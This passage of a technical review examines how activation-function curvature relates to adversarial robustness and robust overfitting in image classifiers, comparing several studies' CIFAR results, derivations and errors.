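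Suppose the output must rise by c for the answer to change. Let g be the gradient at the image and ν the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, with ν at least zero. A perturbation of length r raises the output by at most ‖g‖r from the slope and ½νr² from the bend. Setting the sum equal to c and solving for r gives a length below which no perturbation can succeed:

$$\|\delta^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

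Here δ* is the smallest perturbation that fools the network. Its size is its Euclidean length, whereas the experiments limit the change to each pixel.

An upper bound comes from trying one particular perturbation, along the direction u in which the output bends most. The formula is the same except that |gᵀu|, the part of the gradient that points along u, replaces ‖g‖. If the gradient points exactly along u, the two bounds coincide. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured this alignment for the loss on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found an average of 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it. With a gradient norm of 1 and a margin c of 1, the bounds are:

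| Largest eigenvalue ν | Lower bound | Upper bound at alignment 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

With no curvature at all, the distance would be 1. Raising the eigenvalue from 0.5 to 5 removes almost half of the guaranteed distance.

Singla and colleagues offered this as intuition for their experiments and wrote that they "do not rigorously prove a monotonic relationship" between robustness and activation curvature. The bounds compare networks with the same gradient and the same margin, but changing the activation function can change both. For example, a network with ν = 5 and a margin of 2 has a lower bound of 0.72, higher than the 0.62 of a network with ν = 2 and a margin of 1.

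The argument does not fit ReLU. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the Hessian of its class scores is exactly zero at almost every image, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out in a footnote. Taken literally, the bound would make ReLU the ideal activation function. Moosavi-Dezfooli's group avoided the problem in their measurements by comparing gradients at points a finite distance apart, which includes the effect of any corners between them. Singla and colleagues used the exact second derivative in their derivation, left ReLU out of their eigenvalue comparison, and wrote only that they expected similar results for non-smooth functions.

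The argument also doesn't explain why low curvature would reduce overfitting. The bound applies equally to training and test images, so it could explain why low curvature would raise robustness on both, but not why the difference between them would shrink. In the experiments the difference did shrink, mostly because robustness on the training images fell.

### The gap on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs with PGD-10 at a budget of 8/255, following the training setup of Rice and colleagues. They cut the learning rate by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150. They also held out a tenth of the training images, which let them pick the best checkpoint for early stopping without looking at the test images. For the test they used PGD-20 with five random restarts. On CIFAR-10, the robust accuracies were:

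| Activation | Maximum curvature | Training images, end | Test images, end | Gap | Early-stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2 | 92.3% | 47.2% | 45.1 | 50.3% |
| ReLU | infinite | 82.5% | 49.3% | 33.2 | 51.1% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 65.5% | 49.3% | 16.1 | 50.2% |
| Mish | 0.64 | 57.0% | 49.2% | 7.8 | 49.6% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% | 7.2 | 49.4% |

The four smooth functions rank in the same order by gap as by maximum curvature. The gap in clean accuracy also follows this order, from 17.4 points for LiSHT to 5.2 for SiLU. Robust accuracy fell less after its peak for SiLU (0.5 points) than for LiSHT (3.1 points).

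CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so the network sees fewer examples of each. Low curvature looked much more useful there:

| Activation | Training images, end | Test images, end | Gap | Early-stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 93.6% | 18.6% | 75.0 | 22.5% |
| ReLU | 79.9% | 18.8% | 61.1 | 25.9% |
| GELU | 58.0% | 21.6% | 36.4 | 26.3% |
| Mish | 39.7% | 24.3% | 15.4 | 25.9% |
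| SiLU | 37.8% | 24.3% | 13.5 | 25.8% |

At the end of training, SiLU's robust accuracy was 5.5 points higher than ReLU's, and its clean accuracy was 1.1 points higher. Training was otherwise identical, and SiLU adds no settings to tune.

These functions differ in more than curvature, so Singla and colleagues also varied α within the Swish family, x·s(αx), on CIFAR-10.

| α | Maximum curvature | Robust gap | Clean accuracy on training images |
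|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.8 | 75.4% |
| 1 (SiLU) | 0.5 | 7.2 | 85.8% |
| 2 | 1 | 20.1 | 94.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 33.1 | 98.8% |
| 10 | 5 | 38.6 | 99.7% |

The gap grew more than twentyfold across the sweep. GELU and Mish lie fairly close to the same trend, which suggests that the trend is not specific to Swish. ReLU is an exception. Swish approaches ReLU as α increases, but ReLU's gap is five points smaller than Swish's at α = 10, so Swish's gap must eventually shrink as α increases further.

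The last column suggests that low curvature narrows the gap between training and test robustness by keeping the network from learning the training images well. As α approaches zero, Swish approaches x/2, and a network with a purely linear activation function cannot separate the classes well. At α = 0.5, the network misclassified a quarter of its training images even without an attack, and its final robust test accuracy was the lowest in the sweep. Yu and colleagues later found under AutoAttack too that very low curvature reduces robustness.

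### The same effect with a corner

To find out whether smoothness mattered, Singla and colleagues repeated the experiment with LeakyReLU, varying its slope k for negative inputs. Every version they tried has a corner at zero. They ranked the versions by approximate curvature, which is the change in slope at that corner, 1 − k.

| Negative slope k | Change in slope | Training images | Test images | Gap |
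|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 52.7% | 48.7% | 4.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 63.1% | 49.6% | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 69.6% | 49.3% | 20.3 |
| 0 (ReLU) | 1 | 82.5% | 49.5% | 33.0 |
| −0.2 | 1.2 | 85.9% | 48.2% | 37.7 |

(They report ReLU's test accuracy as 49.47% here and as 49.25% in the main comparison.)

The gap shrank from 33 points to 4 even though the activation function still had a corner, so this kind of regularisation does not require a continuous slope. Better gradients could still play some part, because the slope jumped by 0.5 at the corner rather than by 1. But better gradients should have made the training images easier to fit, and the network fitted them much less well.

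Two networks from the sweeps had similar accuracies despite using activation functions with quite different shapes. LeakyReLU with k = 0.2 has a corner, while Swish with α = 2 is smooth. Their robust accuracies were 69.64% and 69.65% on training images, and 49.34% and 49.60% on test images. Their clean accuracies on training images were also close, at 95.4% and 94.6%.

Maximum curvature cannot be the whole explanation either. By the strict definition, every LeakyReLU in the table has infinite curvature, yet their gaps range from 4 to 38 points. In both sweeps, the gap shrinks as the activation function gets closer to linear. LeakyReLU is exactly linear at k = 1, as Swish is at α = 0. Plausibly, the gap depends on how nonlinear the function is over the inputs it receives, and maximum curvature is one rough measure of this. Raising k also changes the response to negative inputs, so the LeakyReLU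 sweep cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of nonlinearity.

### Wider networks and double descent

Classical statistics predicts that test error first falls and then rises as a model grows, because larger models overfit. In deep learning, test error often falls a second time once the model is large enough to fit all its training data, a pattern known as double descent. Rice and colleagues found double descent in adversarial training when they widened a Wide ResNet, which uses ReLU, by adding channels to its layers. Robust overfitting occurred during training at every width they tried.

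Singla and colleagues repeated the experiment with ReLU and SiLU, averaging robust test error over the last three epochs. The ReLU networks again showed double descent, but the SiLU networks' error kept falling as the width increased. A SiLU network with a width factor of 4 did as well as a ReLU network with a factor of 15. The SiLU network had roughly a fourteenth as many weights, since the number of weights in a convolutional layer grows with the square of its width.

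The advantage disappeared in the widest networks, where ReLU matched SiLU, and Singla and colleagues concluded that low-curvature functions may not help large models. All the errors lay between about 48% and 54%. The comparison covered only these two functions because wide networks take a lot of computation to train.

Early stopping might have removed the bump in the ReLU curve too. In the experiment by Rice and colleagues, the lowest error each network reached during training kept falling as the networks grew. SiLU may also only shift double descent to wider networks. If it makes the training images harder to fit, a network would need to be wider to fit them all, and the rise in error might occur at widths beyond those tested.

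### Comparison with early stopping

On CIFAR-10, replacing ReLU with SiLU reduced the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images by 26.0 points. The gap shrank only because the network fit the training images less well, with robust accuracy falling by 26.3 points on training images and by 0.3 points on test images.

With early stopping, the low-curvature functions had the lowest robust accuracy. The best ReLU checkpoint reached 51.06%, compared with 49.41% for SiLU, the lowest of the five. LiSHT, which had the largest gap, did slightly better than GELU, Mish and SiLU. Within the Swish family, the early-stopped α = 10 network had a robust accuracy 0.33 points above ReLU's, although its maximum curvature is ten times SiLU's.

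Singla and colleagues argued that low-curvature functions have a practical advantage because a network that barely overfits can train to the end. Stopping early loses some clean accuracy, which tends to keep rising after robust accuracy has peaked. But on CIFAR-10, the ReLU network stopped early had higher robust accuracy than the fully trained SiLU network, and also higher clean accuracy (81.6% versus 80.6%).

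On CIFAR-100, SiLU kept slightly more of its advantage under early stopping. Stopping early raised ReLU's robust accuracy from 18.8% to 25.9% and SiLU's from 24.3% to 25.8%, which eliminated SiLU's lead in robustness, but SiLU's clean accuracy was 1.1 points higher at those checkpoints. Without early stopping, switching from ReLU to SiLU gave most of the robustness gain that early stopping gave ReLU.

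Other regularisers have a similar record. Rice and colleagues tuned several on a closely related ResNet-18, and none did better than early stopping alone, which gave a robust error of 46.9% on CIFAR-10. At the end of training, the best settings gave 48.8% for cutout (which blanks out part of each image), 49.1% for mixup (which blends pairs of images) and 55.2% for weight decay.

### LiSHT as a test of high curvature

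Singla and colleagues used LiSHT to show that a smooth activation function can do worse than ReLU if its curvature is high. But LiSHT, unlike the other four functions, is also symmetric about zero. *LiSHT* (2019), which introduced the function, presents this symmetry as a strength because negative inputs still produce a gradient.

Swish with α = 4 has the same maximum curvature as LiSHT, 2, but its gap was 33.1 points, 12 points smaller than LiSHT's. Its final robust test accuracy was also higher, at 49.9% against 47.2%. Something other than maximum curvature must account for these differences. LiSHT's V shape is a plausible cause. LeakyReLU with k = −0.2 also turns upwards for negative inputs, though much less steeply, and it had both the largest gap and the lowest test accuracy in its sweep.

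Besides LiSHT, another smooth function, Swish with α = 10, also has a larger gap than ReLU. But that network was at least as robust as ReLU on test images. Its final robust accuracy was 50.6%, the highest in its sweep.

### An independent test with a different result

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) tested three of the same functions in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, which compares many ways to reduce robust overfitting. They cited the claim about low curvature, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at the same budget of 8/255 and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

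| Activation | Training images, end | Test images, end | Gap | Early-stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 89.3% | 37.2% | 52.1 | 45.4% |
| GELU | 96.8% | 38.9% | 57.9 | 43.3% |
| Mish | 94.7% | 40.2% | 54.5 | 46.3% |
| SiLU | 94.4% | 40.0% | 54.4 | 46.3% |

All three smooth functions had a slightly larger gap than ReLU, but they finished training with higher robust test accuracy and lost a little less of it after the peak. SiLU fell by 6.3 points and ReLU by 8.2. Stutz and colleagues judged that the functions did not significantly affect robust overfitting. Each test figure comes from 1,000 images, so its standard error is about 1.5 points, and differences this small could be due to chance.

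The training accuracies are harder to reconcile with the earlier experiment. SiLU's final accuracy on the training images was 56% in Singla and colleagues' experiment but 94% here, higher than ReLU's. The choice of attack cannot explain the gap, because the 94% was measured with AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD-20 and should give a lower figure. Evidently a ResNet-18 with a low-curvature activation function can still fit its adversarial examples closely, much as the two-layer SiLU network can compensate for low curvature with larger weights.

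Limiting how closely the model fit its training data did help when Stutz and colleagues used other methods. AutoAugment, which applies strong random alterations to the training images, kept robust accuracy on those images down to 52.1%. It also reduced the gap between training and test robust accuracy to 6.1 points, about the same as SiLU's gap in the earlier experiment. Final robust test accuracy rose to 46.0%, which was nearly nine points higher than the ReLU baseline but less than a point higher than the same baseline with early stopping.

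The two teams used different training recipes. Stutz and colleagues trained for 150 epochs instead of 200, used PGD-7 instead of PGD-10, and reported a weight decay of 0.005, ten times the other team's. Stronger weight decay normally makes the training images harder to fit, so it does not obviously explain SiLU's closer fit. Neither team tested the activation functions under the other's settings, and the cause of the disagreement remains unknown.

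## The view that a moderate curvature works best

Singla and colleagues tested maximum curvatures of up to 5 within the Swish family and favoured the low end of that range. In a March 2026 preprint, Yu and colleagues extended the range to 50. They report that robust accuracy rises with maximum curvature, peaks when the curvature is between 4 and 10, and then falls. On this view, SiLU, Mish and GELU, whose maximum curvatures are all below 1, bend too gently, while ReLU bends too sharply.

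Yu and colleagues describe the best amount of curvature as unexplored. They do not cite Singla and colleagues, or the 2021 work on learnable activations that had already favoured high but finite curvature.

### Three activation functions from one operation

To vary curvature, Yu and colleagues use a family they call RCT-AF. It starts from softplus with a parameter α:

$$\sigma_0(x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1+e^{\alpha x})$$

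The slope of this function is s(αx), the logistic function from earlier. Multiplying the slope by x gives Swish:

$$\sigma_1(x)=x\,\sigma_0'(x)=x\,s(\alpha x)$$

Differentiating Swish and multiplying by x again gives a third function:

$$\sigma_2(x)=x\,\sigma_1'(x)=x\,s(\alpha x)+\alpha x^2\,s(\alpha x)\,(1-s(\alpha x))$$

Replacing a function f(x) with g(x) = x f'(x) doubles the curvature at zero, because g''(x) = 2f''(x) + x f'''(x) and the last term vanishes at x = 0. Softplus has a curvature of α/4 there, so Swish has α/2 and the third form has α. These are also the maximum curvatures of the three functions.

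| Form | Maximum curvature | Output for negative inputs | α for a curvature of 7 | Largest distance from ReLU at that α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | α/4 | positive | 28 | 0.025 |
| Swish | α/2 | negative | 14 | 0.020 |
| Third form | α | negative near zero, positive further out | 7 | 0.038 |

The three forms treat negative inputs differently, so comparing them at equal curvature is a reasonable way to test whether that treatment matters. But the comparison becomes less informative as curvature rises. At a curvature of 7, all three are within 0.04 of ReLU everywhere, so they are unlikely to behave very differently from one another.

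### The sweep from 1 to 50

The main experiment used DAJAT, a training method introduced in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (Addepalli, Jain and Babu, 2022). DAJAT trains on lightly and heavily altered copies of each image, with separate batch normalisation for the two kinds, and generates adversarial examples in only two attack steps. It also perturbs the network's weights in the direction that raises the loss, which steers training towards weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

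Yu and colleagues trained 150 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one for every whole-number α from 1 to 50 in each of the three forms. They tested each network with AutoAttack at 8/255. The three curves were clearly different when robust accuracy was plotted against α, but nearly coincided below a maximum curvature of 15 when it was plotted against maximum curvature. All three peaked at a maximum curvature between 4 and 10 and fell beyond 10, the third form most steeply.

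With α capped at 50, softplus only reaches a curvature of 12.5 and Swish only reaches 25. The evidence for a decline above 10 therefore comes mostly from Swish and the third form, and the evidence above 25 comes from the third form alone.

The pattern is also hard to attribute to the height of the bend rather than its width, because within each form a taller peak in σ'' is also narrower. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, make this point about a similar family based on GELU, where the area under σ'' is always 1. The largest distance from ReLU is also inversely proportional to curvature, with constants that differ by less than a factor of two across the three forms. Plotting robustness against closeness to ReLU might therefore have aligned the curves almost as well. The width of a bend in practice also depends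 on the scale of the activation inputs.

Yu and colleagues repeated the sweep elsewhere, using only the Swish form:

- ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with two other training methods. One was TRADES, which trains on clean images and penalises any difference between the network's predictions on clean and attacked versions. The other was DKL, which modifies that penalty.
- WideResNet-28-10, a much larger network, on CIFAR-10 with TRADES.
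- ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The text mentions all three training methods here, but the figure's caption mentions only DAJAT.

Robustness peaked at a curvature between 4 and 10 each time. The researchers trained each setting only once because of the cost, and they acknowledge that individual results may vary, so the exact position and height of each peak are uncertain. The overall rise and fall in robustness is less uncertain because it appears across dozens of separately trained networks.

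### The tuned functions against the standard ones

For the main comparison, Yu and colleagues set each form's maximum curvature to 7 and trained the standard activations on CIFAR-10 with the same DAJAT recipe.

| Activation | Maximum curvature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELU | 1 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| SiLU (Swish, α = 1) | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| Mish | 0.64 | 82.63% | 48.75% |
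| LeakyReLU (0.01) | infinite | 84.52% | 51.24% |
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| Third form, α = 7 | 7 | 86.08% | 54.49% |
| Softplus, α = 28 | 7 | 86.65% | 54.57% |
| Swish, α = 14 | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

The best tuned function beats ReLU by 3.4 points and GELU by 3.1, and also has the highest clean accuracy. The ReLU baseline looks sound, since Addepalli and colleagues reported 51.06% to 51.56% for their own ResNet-18 networks, depending on the number of altered copies, and 52.50% with longer training and more attack steps.

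The comparison favours the tuned functions somewhat, because the value of 7 was chosen from the sweep, whereas each standard function was tried only once. Thirteen of the Swish networks alone had curvatures between 4 and 10, and the best of thirteen noisy results tends to be partly due to luck. Still, three different functions at the same curvature had accuracies within 0.3 points of each other. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of each accuracy is about half a point, so luck is unlikely to explain a three-point lead.

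The preprint gives Mish's maximum curvature as 0.362, but the correct value is about 0.64. Mish is x·t(x) with t(x) = tanh(softplus(x)), so its second derivative at zero is 2t'(0). Softplus equals log 2 at zero and tanh(log 2) is 0.6, so t'(0) is (1 − 0.6²) × 0.5, or 0.32, and the curvature there is 0.64. The maximum, slightly to the left of zero, is about the same. The correction strengthens the preprint's argument. Mish is more robust than SiLU, but the preprint's figure would give it a lower curvature. With the corrected figure, curvature and robustness both increase from SiLU to Mish to GELU.

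GELU is almost the same function as Swish with α = 1.7, so it also shows roughly where the improvement happens. Moving from SiLU to GELU adds 3.6 points, and moving from GELU to a curvature of 7 adds another 3.1. More than half of the rise therefore happens below a curvature of 1, far from the recommended range.

ELU is an exception, with the highest curvature of the standard smooth functions and by far the lowest robustness. Its low robustness may partly reflect the training setup, because *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that switching to ELU had little effect on the clean or adversarial accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks. Dang and colleagues found that CELU, which is identical to ELU at α = 1, beat ReLU on both clean and robust accuracy when they generated adversarial examples with many PGD steps.

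SiLU's score may also be specific to this setup. Addepalli and colleagues trained a variant of ResNet-18 with Swish, using DAJAT with a different image alteration, and it reached 51.58% under the GAMA attack. On their other CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks, GAMA gave figures within about a third of a point of AutoAttack's. The Swish network's result is more than three points above SiLU's score here, although the network also benefited from several other training changes.

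### Curvature of the loss with respect to the weights

Yu and colleagues argue that below a curvature of 4, the activation is too close to linear for the network to fit the data well, while above 10, it makes the loss too sharp, meaning that small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot. Researchers have often associated flat minima, where the loss changes slowly, with better performance on new data.

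The argument about sharpness relies on the weight Hessian, whereas Singla and colleagues used the input Hessian. Take the network with one hidden layer again, with output f, target y and squared loss L = ½(f − y)². Differentiating the loss twice with respect to one hidden weight gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial W_{ij}^2}=\left(w_{2,i}\,\sigma'(z_i)\,x_j\right)^2+(f-y)\,w_{2,i}\,\sigma''(z_i)\,x_j^2$$

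The first term depends only on the activation's slope and is never negative. The second contains the activation's second derivative, σ'', multiplied by the prediction error, f − y. Adversarially trained networks make larger errors than ordinary ones, so σ'' should matter more for them.

Let w₂, x and the slope be 1, 1 and 0.5, for example, and let the prediction be off by 0.1 in either direction:

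| σ''(z) | Second derivative of the loss, error +0.1 | Second derivative of the loss, error −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.95 | −0.45 |
| 50 | 5.25 | −4.75 |

Large positive and negative entries could cancel in a sum, so Yu and colleagues square the entries before averaging them. In this example, the average of the squares is 0.0625 + 0.01σ''², which grows steadily with σ''. The formula could therefore explain why the loss becomes sharper at high curvature, but not why it would at low curvature.

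ReLU is a problem for this argument, as it was for the argument from the input Hessian. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where software also sets it to zero, so the second term disappears. Yet Yu and colleagues attribute ReLU's lower robustness to a sharp loss caused by infinite curvature. A ReLU network's weight gradient can still change abruptly as units switch on and off, but these pointwise second derivatives don't capture those changes.

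A high maximum of σ'' also does not guarantee a high average. If the activation inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the average of σ'' approaches 0.40 as the peak becomes taller and narrower, because fewer units fall within the bend but each one that does contributes more. A taller, narrower peak can still raise the average of the squares, but the effect is much less direct than in the formula for a single unit.

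Dauphin and colleagues tested whether σ'' matters in ordinary training by changing it without changing the activation or its slope. On ImageNet, ReLU and GELU networks both reached 76.8% accuracy. Adding a penalty on the size of the weight gradient improved the GELU networks and harmed the ReLU networks. The update for this penalty contains the Hessian, and therefore σ''. When they gave ReLU an artificial, bell-shaped second derivative in the update, it nearly matched GELU. When they set GELU's second derivative to zero, it did about as badly as ReLU.

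Without the penalty, raising the peak of σ'' did not affect accuracy. This is some evidence against the sharpness explanation, because adversarial training, like training without the penalty, does not normally use the Hessian in its updates. DAJAT's weight perturbation resembles sharpness-aware minimisation, which Dauphin and colleagues found to work with both ReLU and GELU. They attribute this to its use of gradients at points a finite distance apart, which makes it less sensitive to σ'' at any single point. However, their networks were not trained on adversarial examples, and the larger errors in adversarial training could still make σ'' matter more.

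### An error in the formula for deeper networks

Yu and colleagues extend the formula to networks of any depth. Let Dᵢ be the second derivative of the output with respect to a unit's activation input zᵢ, and let Sᵢ be the gradient that reaches the unit's output from the next layer. They calculate Dᵢ from the corresponding values in the next layer:

$$D_i=\sigma''(z_i)\,S_i+\sigma'(z_i)^2\sum_t D_t\,W_{ti}^2$$

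This sum treats each unit t in the next layer separately. But if there are further hidden layers, the gradient at one unit also depends on the activation inputs of its neighbours. The exact expression, which Elsayed, Farrahi and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Scalable Hessian Diagonal Approximations for Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, derive for the loss, contains a term for every pair of units:

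$$D_i=\sigma''(z_i)\,S_i+\sigma'(z_i)^2\sum_{t,u}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial z_t\,\partial z_u}\,W_{ti}\,W_{ui}$$

With one or two hidden layers, the terms for different units are zero and the two formulas agree. With three, they generally differ. Suppose a unit in the first hidden layer affects a unit in the third through two units in the second. A small change in the first unit's input changes the third-layer unit's input by g₁ times as much along one path and g₂ times as much along the other. The bend in the third-layer unit then contributes in proportion to (g₁ + g₂)², but the formula from Yu and colleagues uses g₁² + g₂². Their formula gives a factor of 2 both when g₁ and g₂ are 1 and when they are 1 and −1, but the correct factors are 4 and 0.

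Dropping these terms is a known approximation, which Elsayed and colleagues trace to Becker and LeCun in 1989. It saves much computation because the number of pairs grows with the square of the layer's width. It can also be fairly accurate. In a small network with four hidden layers, Elsayed and colleagues measured how much of each layer's Hessian lay on the diagonal, with 1 meaning all of it. After training, the values ranged from 0.54 to 0.98, compared with 0.09 for a random matrix.

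The mistake does not undermine the main qualitative claim, because every term in the exact second derivative of the output also contains σ'' exactly once. But the formula can give the wrong size, and even the wrong sign, for the effect of curvature in a deep network. The derivation also does not cover the convolutions, batch normalisation or skip connections in ResNet-18.

### The U-shaped measurement

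To test the explanation, Yu and colleagues measured the size of the weight Hessian's diagonal in ResNet-18 networks with different activations on CIFAR-10. It was smallest when the activation's maximum curvature was between 4 and 10, and rose on either side of that range. These networks' clean accuracy dropped as curvature fell below 4, which supports the idea that nearly linear activations make the data harder to fit.

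The curvature that gives the flattest loss closely matches the one that gives the most robust networks, but the two measurements come from different networks. Yu and colleagues measured the Hessian after ordinary training, without adversarial examples. A ResNet-18 trained this way usually fits almost all of its CIFAR-10 training images, which makes f − y close to zero and nearly eliminates the term containing σ''. Dauphin and colleagues note that this part of the Hessian vanishes when a network fits its data perfectly. The measurement therefore tests the explanation in networks where the proposed effect should be weakest.

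The left side of the U also needs another cause, because lowering σ'' should shrink the Hessian term that contains it. Networks with nearly linear activations may have larger remaining errors, slopes or weights, any of which could increase the Hessian. If so, the loss would be sharper because the networks fit the data badly. A much more direct test would be to measure the Hessian in the adversarially trained networks from the sweep and record its two terms separately.

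### RCR-AF, an earlier version of the softplus form

The same group had already tested one of these functions in 2025. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RCR-AF*, proposed the activation

$$\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1+e^{-\alpha x})+x$$

and limited x to between −γ/α and γ/α before applying it. Without the limits, this is exactly the softplus form, because log(1 + exp(αx)) equals αx + log(1 + exp(−αx)). They presented it as combining GELU's smoothness and use of negative inputs with ReLU's property of never decreasing.

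Their explanation, unlike the later one, relied on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Limiting a unit's input also limits its output, which lowers an upper bound on the network's complexity. With γ fixed, a larger α tightens the limits and lowers the bound further. The argument also relies on the activation's slope staying below 1/(1 + exp(−γ)), but at the γ of about 66.7 used in the experiments, that limit is only about 10⁻²⁹ below 1.

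The RCR-AF experiments used ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs with PGD and weight averaging and tested with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy with RCR-AF peaked at 51.96% at α = 36, compared with 49.82% for ReLU and 49.36% for GELU. The figure for Swish is 47.45% in the paper's text but 49.36%, the same as GELU, in the figure caption. Each baseline result is the best of three runs. Each RCR-AF network was trained only once, but the reported peak is the best result across many values of α.

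An α of 36 corresponds to a maximum curvature of 9, within the range the group later recommended. But raising α also narrowed the input limits, from about ±13 at α = 5 to ±1.3 at α = 50. If activation inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the limits affect almost none of them at α = 5, about 6% at α = 36 and 18% at α = 50. The decline after the peak could therefore come from the limits as much as from the curvature. The complexity bound keeps falling as α rises, so it does not predict a peak.

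The 2026 experiments resolve part of this. Softplus without limits still gained 3.2 points over ReLU, so the limits are evidently not necessary. The experiments also suggest that the softplus and Swish forms are the practical choices, because the third form offered no extra robustness but used more than three times as much memory as ReLU and took 51% longer to train in a timing test.

No independent team appears to have replicated either set of results by late 2026. *Curvature Tuning*, from 2025, reports better robustness from adjusting a single activation parameter, but only in networks that are already trained. The nearest independent evidence is the earlier Swish sweep by Singla and colleagues, which also used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. That sweep stopped at a maximum curvature of 5, so it cannot show whether robustness declines above 10.

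## The view that the response to negative inputs matters and the shape should be learned

In *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) recommended high but finite curvature five years before Yu and colleagues did. They also argued that an activation function should give positive outputs for negative inputs, and that training should determine its exact shape by adjusting one or two parameters along with the weights. Larger networks tend to do better in adversarial training, and Dai and colleagues wondered whether a parameter inside the activation function could replace some of the extra weights.

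### Testing shapes without adversarial training

The robustness of an adversarially trained network depends both on the shape of its activation function and on how well training works with that shape. To isolate the effect of shape, Dai and colleagues first trained networks on clean images only. Such networks fail on nearly every image under a strong attack, whatever their activation, so a strong attack would have revealed no differences.

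They used two weak attacks instead. One was PGD with only four steps, combined with a binary search for the smallest budget at which it fooled the network. The other was Square Attack with a budget of 0.031 (just under 8/255), limited to 1,000 queries instead of the 5,000 in AutoAttack. Both tests left out images that the network already misclassified. The main results come from ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with three networks for each shape.

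The comparison covered six families of functions, each with one parameter α and each able to match ReLU or come close to it.

| Family | Formula | Region it alters | Effect on robustness to weak attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReLU | αx if x ≤ 0, otherwise x | negative inputs | higher for α < 0, unless α is far below zero |
| PELU | α(eˣ − 1) if x ≤ 0, otherwise x | negative inputs | same as PReLU |
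| PSiLU | x·s(αx) | near zero | rises with α, then falls |
| PSoftplus | (1/α)log(1 + exp(αx)) | near zero | same, but less pronounced |
| PReLU⁺ | 0 if x ≤ 0, otherwise αx | positive inputs | no consistent trend |
| ReBLU | 0 if x ≤ 0, otherwise x + α(√(x² + 1) − 1) | positive inputs | no consistent trend |

When α is negative, PReLU and PELU give positive outputs for negative inputs. With α = −0.5, an input of −2 gives an output of 1 from PReLU and 0.43 from PELU. PSiLU and PSoftplus, the Swish and softplus families described earlier, both did best with α above 1, which gives them higher curvature than SiLU or ordinary softplus.

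Dai and colleagues repeated the tests with one network per shape on other architectures and datasets. The trends for PReLU, PSiLU and PSoftplus also appeared in WideResNet-28-10 and VGG-16, and were clear on CIFAR-100. They were not clear on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images, where results from the two attacks did not always agree.

The lack of a trend on the positive side is weaker evidence than it looks. For positive α, PReLU⁺ is ReLU multiplied by α, and batch normalisation after the next convolution cancels most of that scaling. Only ReBLU changes the shape for positive inputs by more than scaling.

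The result for negative inputs is ambiguous in the same way as the LeakyReLU sweep, because lowering α from 0 to −0.5 makes the outputs positive but also makes the function more nonlinear. Raising α in PSiLU both increases the curvature and shrinks the dip below zero, which has a depth of 0.28/α. In PSoftplus, a higher α increases the curvature but reduces the positive outputs for negative inputs. These opposing changes might be why PSoftplus showed the weaker trend.

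### PSSiLU

Dai and colleagues combined the two properties that had helped in a new function, the parametric shifted SiLU, or PSSiLU:

$$\mathrm{PSSiLU}(x)=\frac{x\,\left(s(\alpha x)-\beta\right)}{1-\beta}$$

Here α controls the curvature, and β, which must stay below 1, controls the response to negative inputs. At β = 0 the function is PSiLU. With α = 1, it gives these outputs:

| Input | β = 0 (SiLU) | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 |
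|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.03 | 0.52 | 2.10 |
| −3 | −0.14 | 0.18 | 1.08 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −0.19 | 0.04 |
| −0.5 | −0.19 | −0.15 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 2.86 | 2.84 | 2.80 |

PSSiLU is negative for slightly negative inputs. At β = 0.3, the output turns positive for inputs below −0.85, and the slope approaches −0.43 as the input decreases further.

In normally trained networks with α fixed at 1, robustness to the weak attacks rose with β and levelled off at about β = 0.3. But β changes the curvature as well as the response to negative inputs. It divides the second derivative by 1 − β, which raises the maximum curvature from 0.5 to 0.71 at β = 0.3.

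### Learned shapes in adversarial training

For the main experiments, Dai and colleagues trained networks with PGD-10 for 200 epochs and tested them with AutoAttack, both at a budget of 0.031. All the layers of a network shared one α (and one β for PSSiLU), which training adjusted together with the weights. PSiLU and PSSiLU started as SiLU, PSoftplus as softplus, PELU as ELU and PReLU as ReLU. Some networks also saw six million generated images, from a model that had itself trained only on CIFAR-10. The robust accuracies were:

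| Activation | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, generated images added | WRN-28-10 | WRN-28-10, generated images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 44.58% | 53.67% | 45.98% | 59.27% |
| PReLU | 43.53% | 53.66% | 43.62% | 58.74% |
| ELU | 46.76% | 51.59% | 45.85% | 50.79% |
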